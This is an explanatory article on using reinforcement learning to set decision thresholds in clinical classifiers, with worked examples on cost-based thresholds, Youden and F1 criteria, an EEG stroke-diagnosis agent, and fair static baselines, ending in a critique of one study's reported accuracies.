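# Reinforcement-learning decision thresholds in clinical classifiers: how they work, how they fail and how they are regulated

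## Risk scores, decision thresholds and operating points

A diagnostic classifier is software that uses data about a patient, such as a scan or a recording of brain waves, to produce a risk score, which is the probability that the patient has a particular disease. Somebody then has to set a decision threshold. Patients who score at or above it count as positive and go on to a further test, a referral or treatment. Most classifiers apply one threshold to every patient, and it stays the same until a person changes it.

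Some researchers now set decision thresholds with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. *Adaptive EEG-based stroke diagnosis* (Abdulkareem, Yimenicioglu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system. A base classifier reads brain-wave recordings (EEG) and estimates whether a person is healthy or has had one of two kinds of stroke. A second program, a deep Q-network, then raises or lowers the thresholds before the system produces its final classification. Whether these adjustments can help depends on how a fixed threshold behaves.

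### One thousand patients

Suppose that 1,000 people come to a clinic, that 100 of them have the disease, and that the classifier and its threshold sort them like this:

| | Disease present | Disease absent | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at or above the threshold | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Score below the threshold | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The classifier flags 90 of the 100 sick patients, so its sensitivity is 90%. It clears 810 of the 900 healthy patients, so its specificity is also 90%. These two figures are the operating point. The 10 sick patients below the threshold are false negatives (misses), and the 90 healthy patients above it are false positives (false alarms). A doctor interpreting a positive result wants the positive predictive value, which is the proportion of patients with positive results who are sick. Here it is 90 of 180, or 50%.

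Suppose the same classifier, with the same threshold and operating point, is used in a population where 2% have the disease instead of 10%. Of 1,000 people, 20 are sick and the classifier finds 18. It also wrongly flags 98 of the 980 healthy people, so the positive predictive value is 18 out of 116, or about 16%. *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations* (2026) reports gaps of this size in real data. Flagging the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risk gave positive predictive values of 14% and 15% in two datasets with a cohort design, which keeps the event as rare as it is in practice. The values were 64% and 49% with a case–control design, which enriches the sample with cases. The models also differed, so prevalence does not explain the whole gap.

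A positive label therefore need not mean that disease is likely. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) describes a model that predicts death among neurocritical care patients. At the model's operating point, nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high risk in external data survived to discharge. That proportion may be tolerable if the label only prompts clinicians to look again at a patient, but it would be dangerous if they used the label as a reason to limit treatment.

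Lowering the threshold detects more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and each threshold corresponds to one point on it. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, changing the threshold used for all patients does not affect it.

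The AUC also does not depend on calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the disease. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider dividing every score from an ovarian cancer model by 100. The AUC stays the same, but the scores are no longer calibrated, and even a woman at extremely high risk falls below any sensible threshold.

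### The threshold that costs imply

With calibrated scores, a short calculation gives the best threshold. Take a patient whose risk is p. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, in any common unit of harm, and count correct decisions as free. Calling the patient positive goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Calling the patient negative has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Positive is the cheaper call once p reaches the value at which the two are equal:

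t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the optimal threshold t* is 1/11, or about 0.09. Machine-learning researchers usually cite Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) for this rule.

In medicine, even correct decisions usually involve some harm. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) includes this harm when calculating a threshold for ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The paper measures harm as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer found and treated, 5 for needless surgery and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. Finding a cancer therefore reduces harm by 95 − 15 = 80 percentage points, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), about 6%.

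The threshold calculation is exact, but its inputs depend on judgment. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries gave thresholds ranging from 5% to 40% for the same model. The usually recommended threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer operated on.

### Reasons to move a threshold

Age, symptoms and history change p, but they don't appear in the formula for t*. With fixed costs, the same threshold therefore applies to every patient, and a threshold that varies between patients needs a reason. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) contains a proof that if the scores are calibrated within each group, the optimal threshold is the same for all groups, however much their disease rates differ. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) gives an example of two groups of cancer patients whose risks are distributed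 differently but who share one treatment threshold.

Miscalibration is the most obvious reason to move a threshold. If the formula puts the threshold at a risk of 0.09, and patients who score 0.04 actually have that risk, the threshold belongs at a score of 0.04. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove that such a shift works exactly as well as recalibrating the scores, provided that a higher score never goes with a lower actual risk. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examines software outside medicine that either acts on its own or passes an item to a human reviewer. For a well-calibrated model, the average cost per item was 0.248 with the formula's threshold and 0.234 with a threshold fitted to data. For a badly calibrated model, the formula's threshold gave a cost of 0.99, which recalibration cut to 0.79. Miscalibration justifies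 correcting the threshold once, for everybody, and justifies moving it continually only if the error itself keeps changing, as it does under calibration drift.

Costs can also vary between patients and over time. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives the same kind of rule and then lists where it fails, beginning with cases where costs and benefits differ from person to person. For example, one patient may dread surgery more than another. Wynants and colleagues note that one set of American guidelines lowered the risk threshold for preventing cardiovascular disease in 2013 and that a later one raised it. A threshold policy (a learned rule that sets the threshold case by case) can follow such differences only if someone supplies the costs, because the scans don't contain them.

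Limited staff is also on Corbett-Davies and Goel's list. If 35 patients have risk scores above t* on a day with 20 scanner appointments, the clinic takes the 20 at highest risk, which in effect raises that day's threshold. Sorting patients by risk is enough to choose those 20, but the problem is harder if the clinic must also plan for tomorrow's patients.

The last reason, that the score left out information, is the most relevant to a learning agent. Suppose 100 patients all score 10%, but half have a risk of 2% and half a risk of 18%. The score is calibrated because the average risk is 10%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, t* is 0.09, so all 100 patients are classified as positive, which produces 90 false alarms. A rule that could distinguish the two halves would classify only the riskier 50 as positive, producing 41 false alarms and one miss, equivalent to 51 false alarms.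 No threshold on the score can do this, because all the scores are equal. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove more generally that no rule using only the score does better than applying t* to the recalibrated score.

An agent that receives more information than the score can get past that limit by setting a high threshold for one half and a low one for the other. The agent of Abdulkareem and colleagues also receives 64 numbers from inside the base classifier. But an agent that uses extra information to improve its decisions is working as a second diagnostic model, and a better risk score with a fixed threshold might deliver the same gain.

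### How developers choose a fixed threshold

Costs are the principled basis for a threshold, though many developers let a statistical criterion choose it instead. The results for ADNEX in Wynants and colleagues show how much the choice matters for one unchanged model:

| Threshold | Basis | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Costs of each outcome | 98% | 61% | 64% |
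| 31% | Fewest errors of either kind | 88% | 85% | 80% |
| 41% | Prevalence in the data | 83% | 88% | 83% |
| 50% | Round number | 76% | 90% | 85% |

A popular criterion is the Youden index, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which implicitly weights misses against false alarms according to prevalence. Where 10% of patients are sick, there are nine healthy people for each sick one, so one miss lowers sensitivity as much as nine false alarms lower specificity. Maximising the index therefore treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. At 2% prevalence the ratio becomes 49, though nothing about the disease or its treatment has changed. With these ratios, the formula gives a t* equal to the prevalence, which is why Van Calster and colleagues call the method inconsistent with decision theory.

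A Youden threshold can improve on an arbitrary default. Al Fartousi, Buscot and Gernhardt (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of AI-Based Cloud Software Regarding the Detection of Endodontic Findings*, tested a commercial program on three-dimensional X-ray scans of 358 root-canal-treated teeth, against the judgments of experienced dentists. The manufacturer had fixed the threshold at 0.50. For canals that the original dentist had failed to treat, lowering it to the Youden value of 0.09 raised sensitivity from 69.6% to 97.5% and reduced specificity from 99.6% to 88.5%. The number of affected teeth the program overlooked fell from 24 to 2, while false alarms rose from 1 to 32. The change is worthwhile if overlooking an affected tooth is worse than about 1.4 false alarms, as it surely is when an alarm only prompts a dentist to look again.

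The researchers chose and tested the new threshold on the same teeth, so the measured gain is probably somewhat too high, as they acknowledge. The gain came from a single manual change to the threshold, not from adaptation. Commercial scores can also be badly calibrated. Among teeth to which the same program gave a probability of about 0.5% for an inflammatory lesion at the root tip, 45% had one.

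On hospital wards, the choice of threshold also affects workload. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, studied a warning score that runs from 0 to 100 and predicts cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Across 48,790 admissions to one Korean hospital, the Youden threshold was 15. It caught 78% of events but raised 19.2 alarms per 100 patient-days, of which about one in 84 was correct. Because events were so rare (about 7,400 in three million scored time-points), the Youden index weighted one missed event as heavily as about 400 false alarms. The F1 score, another common criterion, which balances sensitivity against positive predictive value, had the opposite problem. Its threshold of 60 raised only 0.7 alarms per 100 patient-days but caught only 19% of events.

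Jang and colleagues instead based their threshold on how many alarms staff can handle. They took this to be 3 to 10 per 100 patient-days, based on earlier work. Their threshold of 29 gave 6.4 alarms per 100 patient-days, with a sensitivity of 58.5% and a specificity of 95.3%. Compared with the Youden threshold, it produces two-thirds fewer alarms but misses an additional fifth of all events, and the first warning comes about 36 minutes later on average. The study was retrospective and did not measure outcomes of care, so it is unknown whether patients fare better with this threshold. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the score.

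Any threshold fitted to data also reflects chance variation in that data. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* counted one error as equal to 100 reviews. Its fitted threshold depended on a handful of mistakes, and the loss on new data was 0.90 per item, compared with 0.59 for the plain formula. A learned threshold policy has to fit far more than one number, so this risk is greater.

### Agents, and three meanings of "adaptive"

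Reinforcement learning describes a problem in four terms. The agent is the program that makes choices, the state is the information it has when it chooses, the action is what it does, and the reward is the number it receives and learns to maximise. In the stroke system of Abdulkareem and colleagues, the state combines the base classifier's probabilities, the gap between the two highest, and those 64 internal numbers. The action is to raise or lower a threshold by 0.02 or leave it unchanged. The reward is +2 if the final label is right and −2 if it is wrong, less 0.1 for any change. Only the reward can reflect how serious each kind of error is for the clinic, and here every wrong label carries the same penalty.

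Writers call several different arrangements "adaptive". With a frozen policy, the agent finishes learning before anyone uses it, and its thresholds differ between patients only because the patients differ. With periodic retuning, people change the threshold, as when a hospital reviews its alarm counts and moves a threshold from 29 to 33. With online learning, the policy keeps updating itself from the cases it meets in clinical use. Abdulkareem and colleagues mention policies that "re-tune operating points online" in their introduction, but they trained their agent offline and tested it frozen, so their results are evidence only about a frozen policy.

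Regulators use "adaptive" more narrowly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists "adaptive model" in its glossary as a synonym for a model that keeps learning, in contrast to a locked one. ISO/TS 24971-2, a technical specification from the standards body ISO, likewise separates retraining after a period of use from continuous learning on patient data. A 2019 FDA discussion paper gives the practical test: after an adaptive system has learned in use, the same inputs may produce a different output from the one the agency originally cleared. By this test, a frozen policy is not adaptive, provided that every patient starts from the same thresholds, because identical patients seen a year apart get the same output.

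## How a deep Q-learning agent moves a threshold

In the stroke system of Abdulkareem and colleagues, the base classifier takes one minute of EEG from 32 electrodes and measures the signal's power in ten frequency bands at each electrode. A neural network condenses the resulting 320 numbers into 64, and its last layer turns those into three probabilities that add up to one: healthy, ischaemic stroke (a blocked artery in the brain) and haemorrhagic stroke (a bleed).

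### From probabilities to a label

The system chooses among three classes, so it needs a threshold for each. A class qualifies when its probability reaches its threshold. If several classes qualify, the system outputs the most probable of them. If none qualifies, it outputs the most probable class and flags the result as low-confidence.

The agent's state consists of 68 numbers: the 64 from the network, the three probabilities and the gap between the two largest probabilities. Each move changes one threshold by 0.02. Abdulkareem and colleagues say this threshold belongs to the "currently selected class", which most naturally means the class that the system is about to output. Every threshold must stay between 0.2 and 0.9.

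Those limits prevent the agent from changing the label when the base classifier gives one class a probability above 0.8. The other two classes then share less than 0.2, and a class with a probability below 0.2 can never qualify. Neither can be chosen as the fallback, because the most probable of three classes always has a probability of at least a third.

Because the threshold can't fall below 0.2, a patient with a 15% probability of haemorrhage and an 85% probability of being healthy always gets the label "healthy". With two outcomes, a threshold of 0.2 is right when a miss is four times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is more harmful than that, the threshold should be lower, but the floor prevents it.

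### One patient, one move

Suppose the base classifier gives a patient these probabilities: healthy 0.06, ischaemic 0.49, haemorrhagic 0.45. The ischaemic threshold is 0.48 and the haemorrhagic threshold is 0.44. Both stroke probabilities exceed their thresholds, so the patient gets the more probable label, ischaemic. If the agent then raises the ischaemic threshold to 0.50, only the haemorrhagic probability still exceeds its threshold, and the label changes to haemorrhagic. The probabilities haven't changed, and ischaemic stroke is still the more probable of the two.

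With 2 points at stake on the final label and a charge of 0.1 for moving, the agent's options for this patient come out as follows:

| Action | New ischaemic threshold | Label | Reward if the stroke is ischaemic | Reward if it is haemorrhagic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | 0.50 | Haemorrhagic | −2.1 | +1.9 |
| Leave | 0.48 | Ischaemic | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Lower | 0.46 | Ischaemic | +1.9 | −2.1 |

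Lowering the threshold is never worthwhile here, because the selected class already has the label and a lower threshold cannot take it away. The move incurs a 0.1 penalty and can benefit the agent only if the lower threshold still applies to a later decision.

The difference between the two labels matters because the treatments conflict. HealthDay's *Guideline Updated for Early Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke* describes intravenous thrombolysis, a drug treatment that dissolves clots, as a mainstay for ischaemic stroke. In a patient who is bleeding into the brain, the same drug can make the bleeding worse. Abdulkareem and colleagues intend the system as an adjunct that helps staff decide who needs further diagnostics first, not as a basis for treatment, and a CT or MRI scan still establishes the type of stroke. With that safeguard, the most harmful error is probably labelling a stroke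 patient "healthy", which delays the scan.

### How the agent learns which move to make

A Q-value is an estimate of the total reward from taking a given action in a given state and acting as well as possible afterwards. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates Q-values. Here it takes the 68 numbers as input and returns three Q-values, one per action. A frozen policy takes the action with the highest Q-value.

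The network starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects them by trial and error. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it applies this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q_target(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose the network values "raise" at 0.50 for the patient above. The patient has a haemorrhage, so the reward is 1.9, and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 1.00. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, raising now looks worth 1.9 + 0.99 × 1.00 = 2.89, which is 2.39 more than the old estimate. The learning rate α, here 0.0001, sets the fraction of that gap the update closes, so in a simple table of values the new estimate would be 0.50024. In a network, the learning rate scales a change in the connection weights, so the estimates for similar patients shift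 too.

Three standard techniques make this process more reliable. The system stores its last 10,000 experiences and learns from random batches of 64, because consecutive cases are too similar. It computes the next state's value with a second copy of the network, Q_target, which it updates only every 500 steps so that the learning target doesn't shift with each update. It also explores by taking random actions, whose share falls from 100% to 5% over the first 20,000 steps. The training was done offline on recordings, so the random actions affected no patient.

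The training split is small for such a network. It contains 90 one-minute segments from 24 patients, while a network of the stated size has about 17,000 adjustable weights. At one segment per step, the agent would process each segment more than 200 times before exploration reached its minimum. This would give it ample opportunity to memorise individual patients.

### What the state leaves out

None of the 68 numbers in the state depends on the thresholds, so moving a threshold does not change the state. A frozen policy that has just chosen "raise" must therefore choose it again. For the same patient, the first move left the ischaemic threshold at 0.50 and changed the label to haemorrhagic. The second move raises the threshold for haemorrhagic, the newly selected class, from 0.44 to 0.46. The patient's haemorrhagic probability of 0.45 is now too low, so no class meets its threshold and the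 system falls back on the most probable class, ischaemic.

The agent has taken the same action twice in the same state, with opposite effects. If the patient has a haemorrhage, the first move earns +1.9 and the second −2.1. The network can assign only one value to "raise" in that state, so it learns some average of the two. Q-learning assumes that the state contains everything from the past that affects what comes next (the Markov property), but this state omits the three thresholds. Adding them, for a total of 71 numbers, would fix the problem.

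The omission is harmless if every patient starts from the same thresholds and the agent makes exactly one move. But a single move of 0.02 can change a label only when the selected class's score is less than 0.02 above its threshold, and few patients will fall in that range. Allowing several moves per patient would let the agent change more labels, but it would also bring back the problem of the repeated action.

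The thresholds might instead carry over from one patient to the next. Abdulkareem and colleagues do not make this clear, because they give neither starting values for the thresholds nor a rule for resetting them. If the thresholds do carry over, two patients with identical recordings could receive different labels because the previous patient's recording had raised a threshold for one of them. There is no obvious medical reason for this, since one person's EEG carries no information about whether the next person's stroke is a clot or a bleed.

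Without carry-over, the agent's move on one patient has no effect on the next, and the term for future reward is the same on average whichever action it takes. The task is then a series of separate decisions, known as a contextual bandit. A deep Q-network can handle such a task, but the future-reward term adds only noise. That noise could be large, because with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 69 steps later still counts half as much as an immediate one.

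### A threshold that depends on the patient makes a new classifier

Abdulkareem and colleagues present learned threshold control as a way to adjust the operating point "without retraining the base classifier". Although the base classifier stays the same, the rule used to make decisions about patients changes.

A classifier gives a patient with data x a risk score p(x). With a fixed threshold t, it calls the patient positive if p(x) ≥ t. A threshold policy replaces t with τ(x), which depends on the patient's data, so the rule becomes p(x) ≥ τ(x). This is equivalent to using a new score, p(x) − τ(x), with a fixed threshold of zero. The new score can rank patients quite differently from the old one. If the policy were free to choose any threshold, it could reproduce any decision rule by setting a threshold of 0 for every patient it is to call positive and a threshold above 1 for everyone else.

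In the stroke system, limiting thresholds to between 0.2 and 0.9 removes some of this freedom. Lowering one class's threshold to 0.2 and raising the others to 0.9 can still give that class the label whenever its probability is at least 20%, even if another class is much more probable.

A hospital can't read the combined system's performance off the base classifier's ROC curve, because each point on that curve is calculated with one threshold for all patients. Using different thresholds for different patients can put the system's operating point above or below the curve, and the hospital can find out which only by testing the combined system.

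The agent's 68-number state also adds no new information, because all of it derives from the 64 numbers that the base classifier's last layer already had. It doesn't include the patient's age, symptoms or time since onset. The agent can still improve on the last layer if that layer used its inputs poorly, but so could a replacement layer trained in the ordinary way on the same 64 numbers and diagnoses.

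### What behaviour the reward favours

Let q_k be the probability that a patient belongs to class k, given everything in the state. Suppose a correct label earns a and a wrong label costs b, whatever the class. The expected reward for choosing label k is

a × q_k − b × (1 − q_k) = (a + b) × q_k − b

Since a and b are the same for every class, the best choice is always the label with the highest q_k, whether a and b are +2 and −2 or +1 and −100. Abdulkareem and colleagues write that the agent is meant "to target clinically preferred sensitivity–specificity trade-offs", but their reward contains no such preference.

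For the patient with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.45, leaving the threshold alone has an expected reward of 4 × 0.49 − 2 = −0.04. Raising it gives 4 × 0.45 − 2 − 0.1 = −0.30. If the base classifier's probabilities are right, switching the prediction to haemorrhagic therefore lowers the expected reward. Switching raises it only if, given the 64 numbers, haemorrhage is the more probable diagnosis by more than 2.5 percentage points, the margin needed to offset the 0.1 penalty for moving the threshold.

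A classifier that prefers the most probable class tends to miss the rarer kind of stroke, which is haemorrhagic. Long reports in *2026 Guideline Update* that over 80% of strokes in the United States are ischaemic. If an EEG can't distinguish the two kinds in some group of stroke patients, equal rewards favour labelling them all ischaemic, which would be right more than four times in five but would miss every haemorrhage.

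The same algebra casts doubt on the effect of the choice of reward in this study. Abdulkareem and colleagues tried five pairs of reward values. The pair +3 and −1 is the pair +2 and −2 with one point added to every outcome. Adding a constant can't change which policy is best, provided that the penalty for moving is the same and the agent can't prolong an episode. Yet the reported accuracy was 90.0% with the first pair and 98.0% with the second. That gap must come from the training process or from chance, not from a different balance between kinds of error.

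### Rewards that weight errors differently

A reward can express a preference if the penalty depends on which class the system gets wrong. Suppose the penalty for missing a haemorrhage is 10 points instead of 2. For the patient above, the label "ischaemic" now has an expected reward of 0.49 × 2 − 0.06 × 2 − 0.45 × 10 = −3.64, while raising the threshold still gives −0.30. Raising the threshold becomes the right decision, even though the probabilities haven't changed. But anyone with the probabilities and penalties can do this calculation directly, so learning adds something only if the probabilities are wrong or the decisions affect one another.

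Some developers base the penalties on the number of cases in each class. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-class Imbalanced Training*, Yang, El-Bouri and colleagues (2022) made the reward for each class inversely proportional to its frequency in the training data. For one task, detecting COVID-19 from emergency patients' blood tests and vital signs, they trained on 20 negative cases for every positive one. A positive case therefore counted 20 times as much as a negative one, so labelling a patient "positive" has the higher expected reward when the risk of COVID-19 is above 1/21, or about 5%.

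That threshold equals the prevalence in the training data, so this reward is open to the same objection as the Youden index.

Yang, El-Bouri and colleagues also faced the problem that one patient's label does not affect who comes next. They created a link artificially by ending the training episode whenever the agent misclassified a case from the rare class. A miss then forfeits all the rewards that would have followed, so the effective penalty exceeds the factor of 20. The Q-network is itself the classifier, and no agent moves a threshold. The researchers tuned an ordinary fixed threshold afterwards to meet the clinical requirement of 90% sensitivity, rather than building that requirement into the reward. With that threshold, the method had the best scores for balanced classification in three of four groups of English hospitals, and boosted decision trees, a conventional method, did best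 in the fourth.

Other developers would like the agent to maximise the F1 score directly. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Effective Medical Diagnosis* that F1 cannot be written as a sum of rewards for individual patients. The value of one correct decision depends on all the others. In the clinic with 90 true positives, 90 false alarms and 10 misses, F1 is 0.64, and finding one more sick patient raises it about as much as avoiding 2.1 false alarms. The equivalent would be 19 false alarms at an F1 of 0.1 and 1.2 at an F1 of 0.9. An agent that maximises F1 therefore gives misses less weight relative to false alarms as it improves, for no medical reason.

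Yu and colleagues get around the mathematical obstacle by turning the search for the best F1 score into a set of ordinary reinforcement-learning problems. Their agent orders panels of blood tests one at a time, each at a cost, and then declares the patient positive or negative. F1 rises with both true positives and true negatives, so the policy with the best F1 must have the most true negatives possible for its number of true positives and its testing budget. They prove that every policy that meets this condition also solves a reinforcement-learning problem in which a true negative earns a reward of 1, a true positive earns a reward of λ, and each test carries a penalty. They solve this problem for many values of λ and the penalty, and can then compare the F1 scores of the resulting policies.

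Each value of λ sets a threshold. Declaring a patient positive becomes the better choice once λ × q reaches 1 − q, which happens at a risk of 1/(1 + λ), so λ = 9 gives a threshold of 10%. If all the test results were already available, trying different values of λ would be the same as trying different fixed thresholds. The agent is useful because it also chooses the tests, and each result changes the information available for choosing the next one. Yu and colleagues report savings of up to 85% in testing costs.

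### Threshold agents outside medicine

When banks set thresholds for fraud alerts, earlier decisions do affect later ones. Shen and Kurshan (2020), in *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems*, simulated a bank whose staff can process 500 fraud alerts a day and whose system drops the rest. A low threshold in the morning can therefore use up the capacity needed for a large fraud in the evening. The clinic with 20 scanner appointments would face the same problem if its patients arrived through the day and nobody knew who was still to come.

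Every hour the agent picks one of 11 thresholds. Its state consists of the hour, the value of the fraud caught and missed, the capacity used so far, and the current threshold, which the stroke agent's state does not include. The reward is the money saved minus the money lost, multiplied by the hour of the day. Shen and Kurshan added the multiplier to stop the agent from concentrating on the early hours, but it also makes a dollar saved in the 24th hour count 24 times as much as one saved in the first. False alarms reduce the reward only by using up capacity.

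Shen and Kurshan trained the agent on card transactions from March to September 2016 and tested it on October to December. It learned to keep the threshold high early in the day, lower it in business hours and raise it again towards the end. By the end of December it had saved $334,158 net of losses, compared with $317,247 for the best of the 11 fixed thresholds, a gain of 5.3%. They report an average gain of 6%, which matches the difference as a share of what the worst threshold saved. The comparison favours the fixed threshold in one respect, because the best of the 11 could only be picked in hindsight. But the learned policy looks much like a fixed daily schedule, so a rule with one threshold for business hours and another for the rest of the day might capture a good part of the gain. Shen and Kurshan did not test such a rule.

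In other designs the agent is only a search method. *ASTRO* (Yar, Lail and Shah, 2026) detects attacks on water plants from sensor readings. Its agent's state consists only of the current threshold, which each action raises or lowers by 0.01. The reward after each action is the F1 score over a whole validation set. Scoring the whole set at once avoids the difficulty that Yu and colleagues describe. But the search ends with a single threshold, 0.51, which the system applies to all new data. Computing F1 for each of the 101 possible thresholds would have found the best value with certainty and without any learning.

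The threshold in Yar and colleagues' study stayed at 0.51, even though the false-alarm rate was 1% on the test set and about 4% on a separate log of normal operation. These results contradict their description of the threshold as adapting to changing conditions.

In *ADT*, Yang, Howley and Schukat (2023) go to the opposite extreme. They also look for anomalies in streams of sensor data, and their agent sets a new threshold of either 0 or 1 for every short window of readings. The anomaly score lies between those values, so a threshold of 0 marks the window as abnormal and a threshold of 1 marks it as normal, almost regardless of the score. The agent therefore chooses the label directly, which is the extreme case of a threshold policy as a new classifier.

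Their reward does distinguish between outcomes. With the weights they chose, a true positive earns 0.9, a true negative earns 0.1, and an error of either kind loses 0.9. The label "abnormal" therefore has the higher expected reward once the probability of abnormality exceeds about 36%, which mildly favours sensitivity.

On data from a water-treatment testbed, the agent reached an F1 of 0.999, against 0.77 for the best fixed threshold. On data from Yahoo's services, the scores were 0.95 and 0.05. This large advantage probably comes from the agent's state, which contains the average and variance of the anomaly scores for the last few windows, and the shares of true and false positives and negatives among those windows. These shares reveal whether the last windows were truly abnormal, information the fixed threshold lacks.

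In the stretch of water-plant data that Yang, Howley and Schukat plot, one attack lasts 975 consecutive time steps and another lasts 732. A rule that repeats the last true label would be wrong only when an attack begins or ends, which happens at most four times in that stretch. The researchers expect weaker performance on isolated anomalies, as this explanation would predict.

*Agent-based dynamic thresholding for adaptive anomaly detection using reinforcement learning* (Yang, Howley and Schukat, 2024) extends the method by converting the two thresholds into a continuous range, and reports good results with incomplete or partly wrong labels. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive reinforcement learning* (2025), extends it further to delayed feedback. Missing labels, wrong labels and delays would all occur in a hospital, where a confirmed diagnosis may take days. But consecutive patients are different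 people, so even immediate, perfect diagnoses of the last two would reveal very little about the next.

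## Testing a learned threshold against a fixed one

A threshold policy is worth having only if it makes better decisions than a static baseline, the same base classifier with one fixed threshold. The result depends heavily on how much effort the researchers put into the baseline.

### What makes a baseline fair

A fair static baseline uses the same base classifier and development data as the policy. Researchers recalibrate its scores on those data and tune its threshold for the goal that the agent's reward is designed to promote, before they use the test set. If the agent adjusts three thresholds, one for each diagnosis, the baseline should also have three tuned thresholds.

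An untuned threshold of 0.5 does not meet this standard, and neither does always choosing the most probable class. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) tested medical vision-language models on yes-or-no questions and turned each model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" into a score. Choosing the more probable answer is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5. A threshold chosen on separate validation data, without an agent, performed better. An agent compared only with the 0.5 threshold would be credited with an improvement that ordinary tuning can produce.

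Researchers also need a common measure for the two rules. Suppose that in the clinic with 1,000 patients, 100 of them sick, the fixed threshold has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, while a policy has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The policy misses 5 patients instead of 10 but raises 180 false alarms instead of 90. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the policy's errors equal 230 false alarms and the fixed threshold's equal 190, so the policy is worse. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the totals are 280 and 290, and the policy is slightly better. But lowering the fixed threshold might also bring its sensitivity to 95%, with fewer than 180 false alarms. Researchers should therefore compare the two rules at equal sensitivity, or weigh misses against false alarms by a ratio that they state in advance.

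If the agent receives more information than the risk score, a fair test also includes an ordinary classifier that is trained on the same inputs and uses a fixed threshold.

### What the stroke study reported

Abdulkareem and colleagues compared their agent with a static version of the same system. Their main measure was macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the three classes. They also tested the frozen system on recordings made with fewer electrodes at another hospital.

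| | Static | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.3% | 98.0% |
| Macro-F1 | 92.8% | 97.7% |
| AUC | 0.963 | 0.992 |
| Calibration error | 0.066 | 0.031 |
| Accuracy, second cohort | 84.6% | 90.2% |
| Macro-F1, second cohort | 87.1% | 92.0% |
| AUC, second cohort | 0.918 | 0.951 |

They state neither the static version's thresholds nor how they chose them. They acknowledge that they did not test two relevant alternatives, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which are standard ways to recalibrate scores. They leave a sweep over fixed thresholds to future work. The study therefore lacks the comparison that would show whether the agent was needed. They also acknowledge that the cohort was modest, that cutting recordings into segments adds no patients, and that the diagnoses came from clinical reports that may contain errors.

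The agent's results varied widely with the reward:

| Reward for a right label / wrong label | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Change in macro-F1 from static (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 / −2 | 97.98% | 97.73% | +4.97 |
| +1 / 0 | 95.37% | 95.95% | +3.19 |
| +1 / −1 | 94.43% | 94.98% | +2.22 |
| +0.25 / −2.5 | 91.15% | 91.33% | −1.43 |
| +3 / −1 | 89.98% | 89.31% | −3.45 |

With two of the five rewards, the agent did worse than the static version on the main measure. Its average macro-F1 over all five is 93.9%, only 1.1 points above the static version. Accuracy varies by eight points across the rewards, which is almost as large as the gain that Abdulkareem and colleagues attribute to the agent. Since all five rewards should favour nearly the same labels, this spread probably reflects unstable training or chance.

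### Figures that do not fit the test set

The test set contained six patients: two healthy, two with ischaemic stroke and two with haemorrhagic stroke. They contributed seven recordings, which the researchers cut into 21 one-minute segments. Each count allows only certain accuracies:

| Unit scored | Number | Highest possible accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 6 | 83.3%, 100% |
| Recordings | 7 | 85.7%, 100% |
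| Segments | 21 | 85.7%, 90.5%, 95.2%, 100% |

None of them yields 89.3% or 98.0%. Averaging each patient's share of correct segments doesn't either, since the nearest possible values are 88.9% and 97.2%. It would take at least 693 cases to produce both 89.32% and 97.98%. Averages over many training runs could also produce such figures, but Abdulkareem and colleagues describe no repeated runs and report fixing the random seeds.

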